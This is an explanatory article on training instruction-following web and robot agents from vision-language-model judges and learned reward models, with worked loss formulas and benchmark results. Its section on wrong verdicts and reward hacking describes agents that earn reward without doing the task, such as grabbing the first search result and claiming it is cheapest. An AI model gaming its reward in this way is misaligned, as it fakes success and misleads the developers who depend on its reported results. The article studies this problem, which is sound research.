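# Training Agents from Vision-Language Model Ratings of Whole Trajectories

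## Agents, instructions and the problem of deciding what counts as success

An instruction-following agent is a computer program that tries to carry out requests made in ordinary language by acting in an environment, such as a website, a video game, a desktop computer or a room with a robot in it. Developers often improve such agents by letting them attempt tasks and strengthening the behaviour that led to success. This requires a way to tell success from failure in many thousands of attempts without a person watching each one. One candidate is a vision-language model (VLM), a general model that takes images or video and text as input and answers in text. The developer shows the VLM a recording of an attempt, asks how well the attempt fulfilled the request, and trains the agent on the answer.

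At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 910 tasks on copies of a shopping site, a classifieds site and a forum. Each observation contains the web address, the open tabs and the content of the page. The agent can click, type, scroll and go back, as a person would in a browser, or stop and give an answer. Training changes the agent's policy, which is the part that chooses the next action based on the instruction and what the agent has seen so far. A trajectory is the full record of the observations and actions in one attempt.

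*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (Interactive Agents Team, 2021) uses the Playhouse, a simulated home where an agent can move, turn and grab up to 15 times a second. Human players spent an average of 39 seconds on each instruction, so a trajectory for one request can contain several hundred actions.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error on a number, the reward, which says how good the behaviour was. In the textbook version the environment gives a reward after every action, and the agent maximises the sum of these rewards, with later ones usually discounted. For instruction-following a single number at the end is common: in VisualWebArena the reward is 1 at the final step if the agent has reached the goal and 0 otherwise. Write q for the instruction, τ for the trajectory and R(q, τ) for the reward. Training then looks for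 the policy π with the highest

J(π) = E[R(q, τ)],

the average reward over the instructions and over the trajectories that π produces. The formula takes R for granted, and R is the hard part.

### An instruction is not yet a reward

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) uses the instruction "add the cheapest opaque phone case to the shopping cart" to show how much a short request to a web agent leaves open. The instruction doesn't specify whether the agent must sort the products by price, whether it should use the advanced search, or how opaque the case has to be. A person who watches the recording can usually settle such points on the spot, but someone writing a rule has to settle them in advance, for every product the agent might pick.

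It is hard to write a rule that checks whether an agent has put the cheapest opaque phone case in the cart. "The cart holds a phone case" would accept a transparent case at forty dollars. "The cart holds the cheapest phone case in the shop" also fails, because the cheapest case may be transparent. The rule has to identify which cases are opaque, and the shop may record that only in photographs and sellers' descriptions. Somebody therefore has to go through the catalogue beforehand and write down the right product. VisualWebArena does this for a similar task, buying the least expensive red blanket. Its code opens the latest order and looks for one product number and the word "Red". This works because the site is a frozen copy. In a live shop the right answer could change overnight, and some requests have no single right answer. Koh and colleagues remark that, for a green hoodie under ten dollars,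 it would be infeasible to list every product that qualifies.

In *WebShop* (2022), an earlier simulated shop, annotators start with a target product and write an instruction for it. A program then compares the hidden attributes of the agent's purchase with those of the target and gives a reward between 0 and 1. Even with a known target, the formula needs a text-matching term to distinguish different kinds of product, since butter and plant-based meat can both be "cruelty-free", "non-GMO" and sold in packs of two.

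The household counterpart is a robot asked "to set a cup down near you". The Interactive Agents Team (2022) explained in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward for this request must handle the many ways of phrasing it and the many ways of fulfilling it or failing to, not depend on the cup's colour, and define "near". In a simulator, a program can read the cup's position directly and check in one line of code whether it is within half a metre, though the programmer chose that distance, not the speaker. A robot in a real kitchen has only its sensors to locate the cup.

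The team's earlier paper called it infeasible to program rewards for the Playhouse, where requests ranged from putting a book on a shelf to "Bring food to the table so that we can eat". It argued that nobody can foresee all the possible interactions and that the criteria for satisfaction are often ambiguous or subjective. Such criteria are a problem for every source of reward, including people, because no rater can satisfy two people who disagree about what "near" means.

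### Three sources of reward

A learned reward model is a network that developers train on feedback about behaviour and then use to score the agent in place of the source of that feedback. For household requests like the one about the cup, the Interactive Agents Team asked raters to watch recordings and mark the moments where the agent made progress or went wrong. The team collected about 5.1 million marks across about 365,000 episodes and trained a reward model on them.

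A VLM judge is a VLM that receives an instruction and a trajectory and returns a verdict, score or preference. In the phone case, it would judge from the screenshots and clicks whether the right product ended up in the cart. *Weblica* (2026), a project on training environments for web agents, used a VLM judge because many web tasks are too open-ended for a program to evaluate.

A program check is code, written by hand or generated, that inspects the state of the environment and returns success or failure. The red-blanket test is one example. Unlike the other two methods, a program check has direct access to the facts. It can read the order itself, whereas a judge sees only what the recording shows.

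The borders between these categories are not always sharp. Some of VisualWebArena's checks fetch a product image and ask a small VLM a question such as "Is this shirt green?". These are still program checks, because hand-written code specifies which image to fetch and which answer counts. *OpenWebRL* (2026) first trained a web agent on the verdicts of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and then, to cut the cost, trained a judge with 8 billion parameters on 12,500 attempts that GPT-4.1 had labelled. Such a distilled judge falls between a VLM judge and a learned reward model. Developers fit it to feedback, as they would a reward model, but the feedback consists of a stronger judge's verdicts, which it is trained to reproduce.

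*SeekJudge* (2026) points out that deciding whether a long trajectory fulfils the instruction determines both how developers measure a model and how well they can train it. An error in R can therefore make the agent worse and its evaluation less accurate.

### Three questions that divide the methods

Two papers on "rewards from VLMs" may have little in common beyond using a VLM. They can differ on three questions, each of which can be answered independently of the others.

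A policy can be trained on a model's feedback directly or through a reward model fitted to that feedback. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tried both with language models that write summaries and hold dialogues. In the standard arrangement, a language model compares pairs of texts, the researchers fit a reward model to its preferences, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores. In the direct arrangement, the same kind of language model rates each new text from 1 to 10 during training, and that rating is the reward. Both approaches have also been used in robotics. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, fitted a reward model to a VLM's preferences. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, trained the policy directly on a VLM's preferences.

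The rater may judge one frame, a segment or the whole trajectory. Wang and colleagues showed the VLM single images, which is reasonable when an image shows how far a drawer is open. A single image is not enough for the phone case task, because the last screenshot may show an opaque case in the cart but not the cheaper ones the agent scrolled past. A segment from the middle might show the agent sorting by price but end before the agent reaches the cart.

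A judge can rate a whole trajectory without seeing all of it. The judge in *OpenWebRL* receives the instruction, the final response, the recent screenshots and a history of the agent's actions. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robotics paper with household tasks such as covering a pot with its lid, cuts each video to five evenly spaced frames. On simulated robot-arm tasks, agents trained on verdicts from those frames did better than agents whose judge saw the full video or only the last frame. The paper hypothesizes that a long input makes the VLM's task harder. The result is a reason not to assume that more footage gives a better verdict.

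The rater's answer can be a yes or no, a score, or a preference between two attempts. A yes or no can serve directly as R. So can a score, which a threshold can also turn into a yes or no. A preference cannot, because it shows only which attempt was better, and both may have failed. Wang and colleagues nevertheless chose preferences because they regarded the raw scores of such models as noisy and inconsistent. The different forms do not require different models. *Large Reward Models* (2026) specialises one VLM in three ways, to compare, to estimate progress and to recognise completion. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) has one language model rate another's written answers singly, in pairs or as a list.

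| Work | Fitted model in between? | What the rater judges | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive Agents Team (2022) | Yes | Moments within one recording | Marks for progress or error |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Two single images | Preference |
| Luu and colleagues | No | Two segments, three frames each | Preference |
| *From Demonstrations to Rewards* | No | Five frames from the whole video | Yes or no |
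| *OpenWebRL* | No, or a distilled judge | Whole trajectory, with recent screenshots | Yes or no |

### What "reward model" means

The field's terminology obscures the first of these questions. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent for 3D games that learned from its own attempts. Gemini, Google's general model, scored the video of each attempt from 0 to 100 using a written rubric, and a score of 50 or more counted as success. The team calls Gemini in this role a "reward model", although they tuned only the prompt to match human preferences. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for raters of computer-use agents, uses the same term for VLMs that verify trajectories.

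Elsewhere the term means a network trained for the purpose. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) uses one called Robometer, a VLM further trained on a large robot dataset to predict progress and compare trajectories. Like Gemini, Robometer takes an instruction and a video and returns a rating. Andrade and colleagues add the names "judges", "critics" and "value functions".

*Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) usefully distinguishes a frozen VLM that verifies success from a reward model that developers train. Below, "learned reward model" means only a network fitted to feedback on behaviour. A "prompted judge" is a frozen VLM that developers steer only by its prompt, even if its own paper uses a different term.

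### Wrong verdicts and reward hacking

A judge can accept a failed trajectory, which is a false positive, or reject a successful one. In a false positive, for example, the web agent searches for "opaque phone case", adds the first result without looking at other prices, and gets a reward although a cheaper one was two rows down. Andrade and colleagues document a similar case, in which their agent had to buy the cheapest deodorant with the word "killer" on the packaging. It searched for those words and put the first result in the cart, and the VLM judge marked every condition as met.

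A false negative is a successful trajectory that the judge rejects. For example, the agent finds the right case, but the judge rejects the trajectory because the case looks slightly translucent in the photograph.

Both terms assume that the reference judgment is correct, which can be debatable. In another of their cases, an agent had to buy the least expensive canvas print with grapes. It bought the first search result, and the benchmark's script counted this as a success. A stricter VLM judge did not, because nothing in the recording showed that the print was the cheapest. The judge's verdict is a false negative by the script's standard, but someone who wants an agent that checks prices would agree with the judge.

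The effect of the judge's errors depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose the agent succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, and the judge accepts 18 of those successes but also 40 of the 80 failures. The judge recognises 90% of the successes, but only 18 of the 58 trajectories it rewards are successful. Precision is the share of accepted trajectories that are real successes, here 31%. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* therefore calls for a judge with high precision that still accepts enough successes for the agent to learn from.

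Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward without doing what the instruction asked. A false positive is a mistake about one trajectory, but an agent can learn reward hacking from such mistakes. If the judge accepts any attempt that ends with a phone case in the cart and a confident message that it is the cheapest, taking the first result and writing the message earns the same reward as comparing prices, with less work.

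*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Hacking occurs when optimising the reward used in training, the proxy, leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant. Practically every judge is therefore hackable in this sense, so knowing that a judge is hackable gives little indication of how much harm to expect.

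*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead counts a policy trained on the proxy as hacking when it earns less true reward than the base policy it is compared with. Suppose the phone-case agent succeeded in 40 of 100 attempts before training, and the judge accepts 95 of 100 afterwards. If real successes have risen to 50, at least 45 of the accepted attempts failed, but the agent is not hacking by this definition; it would be if real successes had fallen to 30. The plain sense of the term applies to single trajectories, so it covers the rewards for failed attempts in both cases. Since the judge accepts 95 attempts either way, telling the two cases apart requires a measure of success that does not come from the judge.

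## The case for training a reward model

Reinforcement learning needs far more ratings than people can provide. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wrote that such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and that having a person reward all of it would be prohibitively expensive. They instead fitted a reward model to a small amount of human feedback. A VLM costs less per rating than a person, but the same reasoning applies, especially if the agent receives a reward at every step rather than only at the end. Supporters of reward models also point out that these models can learn from failed attempts, and that developers can measure their errors on new recordings before using them to train an agent.

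### From comparisons to rewards

Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, training the policy and the reward model at the same time. While the policy tried to maximise the predicted reward, the system showed a contractor pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour. The contractor chose the better clip, called them equal or declined to compare them, and the system refitted the reward model to all the answers so far. Each answer took three to five seconds. Each experiment used between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time, and contractors saw less than 1% of what the agent did. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand.

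An answer such as "the first clip is better" has to become a number for each moment in the clip. Let r̂(o, a) be the model's reward for taking action a after observation o, and let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of these rewards over the two clips. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, assumes that the chance of choosing a clip is proportional to the exponential of its total:

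P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

The second form comes from dividing the top and bottom by exp(R₁). Only the difference between the totals matters, just as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts who will win. A good reward model gives a high probability to the choices that raters made. Maximising the product of those probabilities is the same as minimising the sum of their negative logarithms, so the loss is

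loss = −Σ [μ log P(1 ≻ 2) + (1 − μ) log P(2 ≻ 1)],

where the sum runs over all comparisons and μ is 1 if the rater chose the first clip, 0 for the second and ½ for a tie.

Suppose the instruction is to set a cup down near the speaker. In the first clip the robot carries the cup towards her, and in the second it carries the cup away. At the start of training, the reward model gives the clips totals of R₁ = 0.5 and R₂ = 1.5, so P(1 ≻ 2) = 1 / (1 + e) ≈ 0.27. The rater picks the first clip, and the loss is −log 0.27 ≈ 1.31. The slope of the loss with respect to R₁ − R₂ is −(1 − 0.27) = −0.73, which pushes R₁ up and R₂ down. Once training has swapped the two totals, the probability is 0.73, the loss is 0.31 and the slope is −0.27. The model therefore learns most from comparisons it still gets wrong. The rater doesn't label individual steps, but each total is a sum over steps, so the correction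 reaches every step in the clip. Over many comparisons, the steps that appear repeatedly in preferred clips end up with higher rewards.

Raters make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. The predicted probability of any answer then never falls below 0.05, and one mistaken label adds at most −log 0.05 ≈ 3.0 to the loss. A harder problem for instruction-following is that adding the same constant to every step's reward leaves all comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged. The rewards therefore have no natural zero, and no particular value means that the task is complete. A model that has to recognise completion also needs another kind of label.

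### The Playhouse agents

The Interactive Agents Team applied this kind of learning to agents in the Playhouse, its simulated home. The team first trained an agent to imitate people. In five-minute episodes, one person set tasks and another carried them out, and the agent learned to predict what the second person did. People then gave this agent instructions, and raters watched recordings from its point of view, marking its actions as positive or negative. When someone asked for a tissue roll to be put on the bathtub, for example, picking up the roll earned a positive mark and dropping it on the floor earned a negative one. Raters made an average of 14 marks per episode.

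The team did not ask raters to compare two recordings, because two episodes could differ in the room, the conversation and the task. They compared moments within one recording instead. A positive mark between an earlier time t₁ and a later time t₂ counts as a preference for t₂. The network estimates a utility U(t) from everything that has happened up to time t, and its loss for such a pair is

−log σ(U(t₂) − U(t₁)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)),

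which is the Bradley-Terry loss with two moments in place of two clips. A negative mark reverses the order. Where raters left no marks between the two times, the loss penalises the squared difference, so that the utility stays flat while nothing of note happens.

The reward at each step is the change in utility, U(t + 1) − U(t). Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final utility minus the initial utility. An agent therefore can't accumulate reward by repeatedly dropping the roll and picking it up again, provided that the utility returns to its old level each time, because it loses on each drop what it gains on the pickup.

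The team also created negative examples for about a third of the episodes, either by swapping in an instruction from another episode, which the agent's behaviour almost never fitted, or by shuffling the agent's spoken replies.

Training live with people would have been too slow, so the team rebuilt the recorded rooms, replayed the human's instructions and let the agent act freely. At the same time, the agent continued to imitate the human players. The replayed human could not answer clarifying questions, so the agent could not learn much about conversation this way.

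On scripted tests of the form "put X next to Y", the resulting agent succeeded about twice as often as one trained by imitation alone. It also beat an imitation-only agent with more than twice as many parameters. In live sessions, people judged 89% of its interactions successful. The paper reports this as 92% of the human rate in one place and 93% in another, which implies that human players succeeded about 96% of the time.

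The team also trained some agents on rewards from six scripted tasks, where code checked for completion. These agents did well on the scripted tasks but poorly on 162 scenarios from real sessions in which people had tried to give difficult instructions. Here the raters' marks used to fit a reward model were more useful than a program's exact rewards, because the marks covered the kinds of requests people make.

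The team then repeated the cycle for one kind of request, building towers. They collected 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent, annotated them, fitted a reward model and trained a new agent, which they used to collect more episodes. Each round produced a better agent, and the second scored higher than people on the task. But the team described its reward model as "local", meaning that its judgements are useful only for behaviour close to what raters have seen, so annotation has to continue as the agent changes.

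### A VLM in the annotator's place

A VLM can monitor the agent in place of a person. The earliest methods did this without prompting the model for a judgment. They used a model such as CLIP, which aligns pictures with captions, to turn the instruction and the camera image into vectors, and the reward was the cosine of the angle between them. *Preference VLM* (2025) calls this reward too coarse for handling objects, because it only partly tracked an expert's progress in a recorded demonstration.

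Wang and colleagues instead query a general VLM in two stages. The VLM first describes two images and compares how well each achieves the goal. It then receives its own analysis and returns 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, or −1 if it sees no difference. They discard the pairs marked −1 and fit a reward model to the rest with the Bradley-Terry loss, treating each image as a clip. Asking for the answer in one stage lowered success on three of the four tasks where they tried it.

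The rest of the loop resembles that of Christiano and colleagues. The policy acts and stores its images, the VLM labels random pairs of them at intervals, and the reward model trains on the labels. After each update, the method recomputes the reward for everything in the agent's memory. The reward model does this with less compute than a large VLM, which would have to process all that experience again.

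Wang and colleagues checked the labels against the true progress in the simulator. In all seven tasks, the VLM gave more correct labels than incorrect ones, and it was more accurate when the two images differed more in progress. The agents matched ones trained on perfect preferences in six of the tasks. They did better on sweeping a cube into a hole, perhaps because the benchmark's reward function also gave credit for grasping the cube, which the task does not require.

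Agents also did worse on every task when the researchers asked the VLM to score each image from 0 to 1 and fitted the reward model to those scores instead of to preferences. In the drawer task, nearly all the scores seem to have been 0, and the reward model learned to predict 0 throughout. Luu and colleagues, who train the policy directly on a VLM's preferences without a reward model, claim to match or beat such fitted rewards.

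*Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also trains a reward model, but uses ratings instead of preferences. A preference carries little information, requires the VLM to process two recordings, and can lead it to make up an answer when both attempts are equally bad. The paper's method, ERL-VLM, asks the VLM to rate a single image or trajectory segment, for example as "bad", "average" or "good".

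The reward model again adds up its rewards over the segment. The method rescales the total to a number R̃ between 0 and 1 within each training batch, and sets boundaries b₀ = 0 ≤ b₁ ≤ … ≤ bₙ = 1 so that each class holds as many segments as the VLM put there. The probability of rating i is then

P(i) ∝ exp(−(R̃ − bᵢ)(R̃ − bᵢ₊₁)).

If R̃ lies between bᵢ and bᵢ₊₁, the two brackets have opposite signs, so the exponent is positive. The exponent is negative or zero for every other class. With two classes split at 0.5 and R̃ = 0.8, the exponents are −0.24 for "bad" and 0.06 for "good", so "good" gets a probability of 0.57.

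Training on ratings brings two problems. The first is that almost every attempt early in training is bad, and a reward model trained on batches of only bad examples learns to rate everything as bad. ERL-VLM draws each batch from all the rating classes and gives rare ones more weight. The second problem is that the VLM's ratings are sometimes wrong. Under the usual logarithmic loss, a wrong label can produce a very large penalty if the reward model gives it a tiny probability. ERL-VLM instead uses the sum of absolute differences between the label and the predicted probabilities. This equals 2(1 − P), where P is the probability the reward model gives to the VLM's rating, so it never exceeds 2. Changing the loss improved the agents more than balancing the batches did.

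Ratings had the largest advantage over preferences where questions were scarce. In ALFRED, a simulated household, Luu and colleagues allowed 1,500 questions for 20 tasks, or 75 per task. Agents trained on preferences learned almost nothing, while those trained on ratings learned all four types of task. For picking up and putting down objects, they even did better than agents that received the simulator's own reward, which comes only on success. The simulator's reward is always correct, so the gain probably comes from the fitted model's guidance during the task. On a real robot arm, with 50 demonstrations per task, success at opening a drawer was 23% with imitation, 37% with a reward only on success and 60% with the fitted reward. Agents trained on ratings with four levels did worse than those trained with two or three, probably because the VLM used four levels less consistently.

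Researchers can also use a fitted model to select the steps an agent should imitate. In *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024) turned the agent's observations into text and asked a language model which steps in a trajectory were productive. For the task "put a clean slice of lettuce in the refrigerator", taking the lettuce to the sink is productive, but cooking it is not. They trained a small model on these yes-or-no answers, used it to pick out the productive steps in new attempts, and trained the policy to imitate those steps.

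Zhong and colleagues needed the expensive model only while collecting the labels. Developers of web agents distil a judge for the same saving. The small model transferred to environments it had not seen, where one round of this training raised task completion by 3.5 to 12.0%. For the same number of output tokens, this training also helped more than having the language model name the right action. Zhong and colleagues observe that criticising an action is much easier than finding the right one when there are many to choose from.

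### Making failures out of successes

Robot datasets consist mainly of demonstrations, most of which succeed. An agent in training mostly fails, so a reward model trained only on successes is poorly suited to rating the agent's attempts. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker et al., 2026) addresses this by turning videos of successes into examples of failure.

Their main method keeps the video and changes the instruction. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, describes the video and plans instructions that the robot's behaviour would fulfil only partly or not at all. Qwen3, a language model from Alibaba, writes them. If the video shows a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove, "place pepper in the shelf" would count as partial progress, since the robot did move the pepper, and "clean the pot on the stove" would count as no success. GPT-5 mini then checks each score against a written rubric and rejects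 the doubtful ones. The other method keeps the instruction and cuts the video short, so that the robot stops partway.

On the rubric, 1 means no relevant change, 3 means good progress with a major requirement or several requirements unmet, and 5 means every requirement was met. This scoring process is too slow to run while an agent trains, so Lee and colleagues used it to label data for two smaller VLMs, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which give a score in one pass. The 45,072 training examples include about 7,300 attempts from RoboArena, a project in which people scored robots on real tasks. The failures among those attempts occurred naturally.

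The five-point scale came from an experiment in Robomimic, a simulator for robot arms. Lee and colleagues trained the same VLM to predict either success as a yes or no, progress as a continuous number, or progress on five levels. Agents trained on either kind of predicted progress learned nearly as fast as those given the true reward, while agents trained on predicted success learned much more slowly. The true reward was also a yes or no, so the slower learning came from the VLM being worse at learning to predict success. This is probably because a wrong yes or no is completely wrong, while a wrong progress score is often off by only one level.

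The main evidence that testing a reward model in advance is worthwhile comes from the same simulator. Lee and colleagues took versions of the five-level model from different stages of its training, along with the untrained original, measured each one's error on held-out recordings, and used each one to train agents. The models' accuracy correlated with the agents' final performance at 0.83. This result comes from versions of one model on three simulated tasks, so it is weaker evidence about how two unrelated models would compare.

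They built a benchmark of 2,831 real-robot episodes and tested 22 VLMs on it, including their own two. They measured mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted score and the correct one on the five-point scale. Selected results follow, with the RoboArena episodes also shown separately.

| Model | Error, whole benchmark | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
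| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before reward training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.902 | 0.936 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

The small trained model came first, but its lead over second-placed GPT-5 mini should be treated with caution because GPT-5 mini had helped to make and check the labels. People verified every test example, but they could see GPT-5 mini's reasoning when they did. This is less of a concern for RoboArena, where the original scores came from people, and the trained model has a clearer lead over GPT-5 mini there. However, its gain over the same model before this training is smaller on RoboArena (0.079) than on the whole benchmark (0.227).

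Removing all manufactured failures from the training data raised the 4B model's error on the whole benchmark from 0.845 to 1.450, and removing only the shortened videos raised it to 1.075. On RoboArena the three versions scored almost the same, between 0.797 and 0.813, so manufactured failures help most on test failures that came from the same process. But those test failures cover many more robots and scenes than RoboArena, which uses a single type of robot, so part of the gain should be real.

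No model was reliable on every task. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.100 on one group of pick-and-place tasks and 1.394 on a two-armed robot handling towels. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, did worse than the older GPT-5 mini. The ranking can't be used to predict how the models of late 2026 would do.

Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm on two tasks that the reward model had not seen. Each run started from the same policy and took its reward from either a person, RoboReward 8B or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained for reasoning about robots. The person gave 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and the models scored each attempt from 1 to 5. The table shows success over 20 trials.

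| Source of reward | Move toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

With 20 trials, one success is worth 5 percentage points, so Gemini's gain on the monkey task is a single trial and could easily be chance. The gaps between Gemini and RoboReward are seven and eight trials. Gemini's rating mistakes were obvious. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer shut, 2 to one that opened it, and 5 to one that ended with the monkey still hanging above the towel. When the researchers asked it to describe the first of these videos, it identified the objects correctly but reported a grasp and a pull that had not happened.

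### Scoring every frame

RoboReward gives one score at the end of an attempt. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) trains a model to score every frame and to learn from failed attempts that nobody has scored. Successful demonstrations are easy to label if we assume that progress rises evenly from 0 to 1. In a failed attempt, the robot may get halfway, drop the object and start again. Somebody would have to label that progress by hand, but anyone can tell that the attempt was worse than a successful one.

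Robometer starts from a VLM with 4 billion parameters and reads an instruction and two videos of eight frames each. The videos have equal length so that the model cannot use length as a clue to quality. Its loss has three terms with equal weight:

L = L_pref + L_prog + L_succ.

The preference term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the better video. It has the same logistic form as the Bradley-Terry loss, but the preference comes from a separate output that takes both videos as input, rather than from adding up rewards. The comparisons therefore improve the rewards indirectly, through the parts of the network that the preference and reward outputs share.

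The progress term applies to each frame of the first video. In a successful demonstration of T frames, the target at frame t is t/T, so the third of eight frames should get 0.375. The model predicts a probability distribution over ten intervals between 0 and 1, and the mean of that distribution is the reward. It scores each frame using only that frame and earlier ones, so it can reward an agent that is still acting. The success term trains the model to label each frame "yes" or "no", with "yes" only at the end of a successful video, which gives "done" a fixed meaning that comparisons cannot provide.

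Liang and colleagues build the pairs in three ways. They pair a successful attempt with a failed or less complete attempt at the same task. They pair videos of two different tasks under the instruction for one of them, and assign the mismatched video zero progress throughout. They also reverse part of a successful video, so that the robot seems to undo its work, and the progress targets fall to match.

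They measured how well the final rewards ranked failed, partial and successful attempts in recordings from outside the training data, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. A model trained on progress alone scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised the score to 0.54, and then adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. The correlation between reward and time in successful videos hardly changed across the three versions (0.93, 0.95 and 0.94). A reward model can therefore track successful attempts closely and still be poor at telling them from failures, which a test using only successful videos would miss.

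### Errors that pass down the chain

A reward model adds a stage between the feedback and the agent, and mistakes can pass through it. If the VLM misjudges an attempt, the reward model learns the misjudgement, and the policy learns whatever behaviour the reward model scores highly. Wang and colleagues warn that a VLM's bias may reach the policy in this way, and advise checking how the agent behaves before using it where safety matters.

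Errors in the VLM's labels do the most harm when they consistently favour the worse behaviour. If the VLM compares two sorts of clip many times and picks the better sort 80% of the time, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the reward model's total rewards for the two sorts differ by log(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.4. Perfect labels would give a larger difference, but the sign is right, so the agent will still learn to prefer the better behaviour. If the VLM picks the worse sort 80% of the time, perhaps because it mistakes a cup held above a table for one standing on it, the difference is −1.4 and the agent will learn to prefer the worse behaviour. More labels of the same kind would reinforce this error.

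Defenders of fitted models can answer that a prompted judge makes the same mistakes and passes them straight to the agent. With a fitted model, developers can at least test it on examples that people have verified, find the type of failure it accepts, and add examples of that type to its training data. RoboReward's error fell when it was trained on manufactured failures, which is evidence that such repairs work. This answer is weaker when the same VLM supplies both the training and test labels, because an error shared by both would not show up in the test.

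A good benchmark result also doesn't guarantee a good reward. Liang and colleagues trained a real robot arm with RoboReward 4B, which had come fourth of 22 on its own benchmark. The model often gave the top score when the robot had picked up the wrong object, so the system ended the attempt early as a success and reinforced the behaviour. The robot's success rate still rose from 20% to 55%, but it reached 85% with Robometer's rewards. RoboReward's developers had anticipated this type of error and included instructions that did not match the video in its training data, but this did not eliminate the error.

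Recordings made in advance cannot contain everything an agent will try once it trains on the reward model. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting feedback during training and found that this stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. The Interactive Agents Team collected more feedback between rounds of tower-building, and the second round took another 66,000 annotated episodes for that one kind of request.

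## The case for letting a vision-language model rate the whole trajectory

With a prompted judge, a developer can write an instruction such as "build a tower" and start training without collecting new annotations. The VLM can already recognize towers, cups and shopping carts to some extent because its training data included a vast range of images and text.

Such a judge can also rate attempts at any task someone can describe in words, because it needs only the description and the recording. This is especially useful when another model invents the tasks during training, since nobody can write checks for them in advance.

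The judge can consider both the end state and how the agent reached it. *Action- and Language-Conditioned Video Assessment for Embodied Control* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to put a coffee cup in the sink, run the water, turn it off and pick the cup up again. The last frame shows the agent holding a cup whether or not the water ran.

Developers can also switch to a better VLM when one is released and keep the same prompt, but the evidence that this improves the judge is mixed. In 2023 a VLM without extra training was no better than chance at recognising success in a simulated house, and by 2024 such models were good enough to improve web and phone agents. But on the RoboReward benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro had a smaller error than Gemini 2.5 Pro overall and a larger one on the RoboArena episodes. Developers therefore need to compare a newer model's ratings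 with human verdicts before using it as the judge.

### From similarity to questions

The earliest VLM rewards measured how well a picture matched a sentence. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) rewarded the agent for the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the task description and the current image. The description "a humanoid robot kneeling" was enough to train a simulated humanoid to kneel. The humanoid learned five of the eight poses they tried, including the splits and the lotus position. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts, and never learned to stand on one leg or cross its arms. Several of the successes required the largest publicly available CLIP model, which is early evidence that a better general model gives a better reward.

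A single image can show a pose, but closing a drawer takes time, so *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared the task description with a video of the whole episode. It reduced 128 observations to 32 frames, encoded them with a model trained on videos of people doing everyday activities, and took the dot product of the video and text vectors. The agent received this number as its reward at the end of the episode and zero at every earlier step. Simulated robots learned to close a drawer, close a door and press a button from descriptions such as "robot closing green drawer". This was already a rating of a whole trajectory, but it is hard to interpret because no particular value means that the drawer is shut, and a developer can't ask the model why one episode scored higher than another.

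In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) replaced the similarity score with a question, such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" They cut each recording into clips, reduced each clip to eight frames and trained Flamingo, a DeepMind VLM, to match human raters' yes-or-no answers. Because it was trained on human labels, this was a learned reward model, though built on a general VLM.

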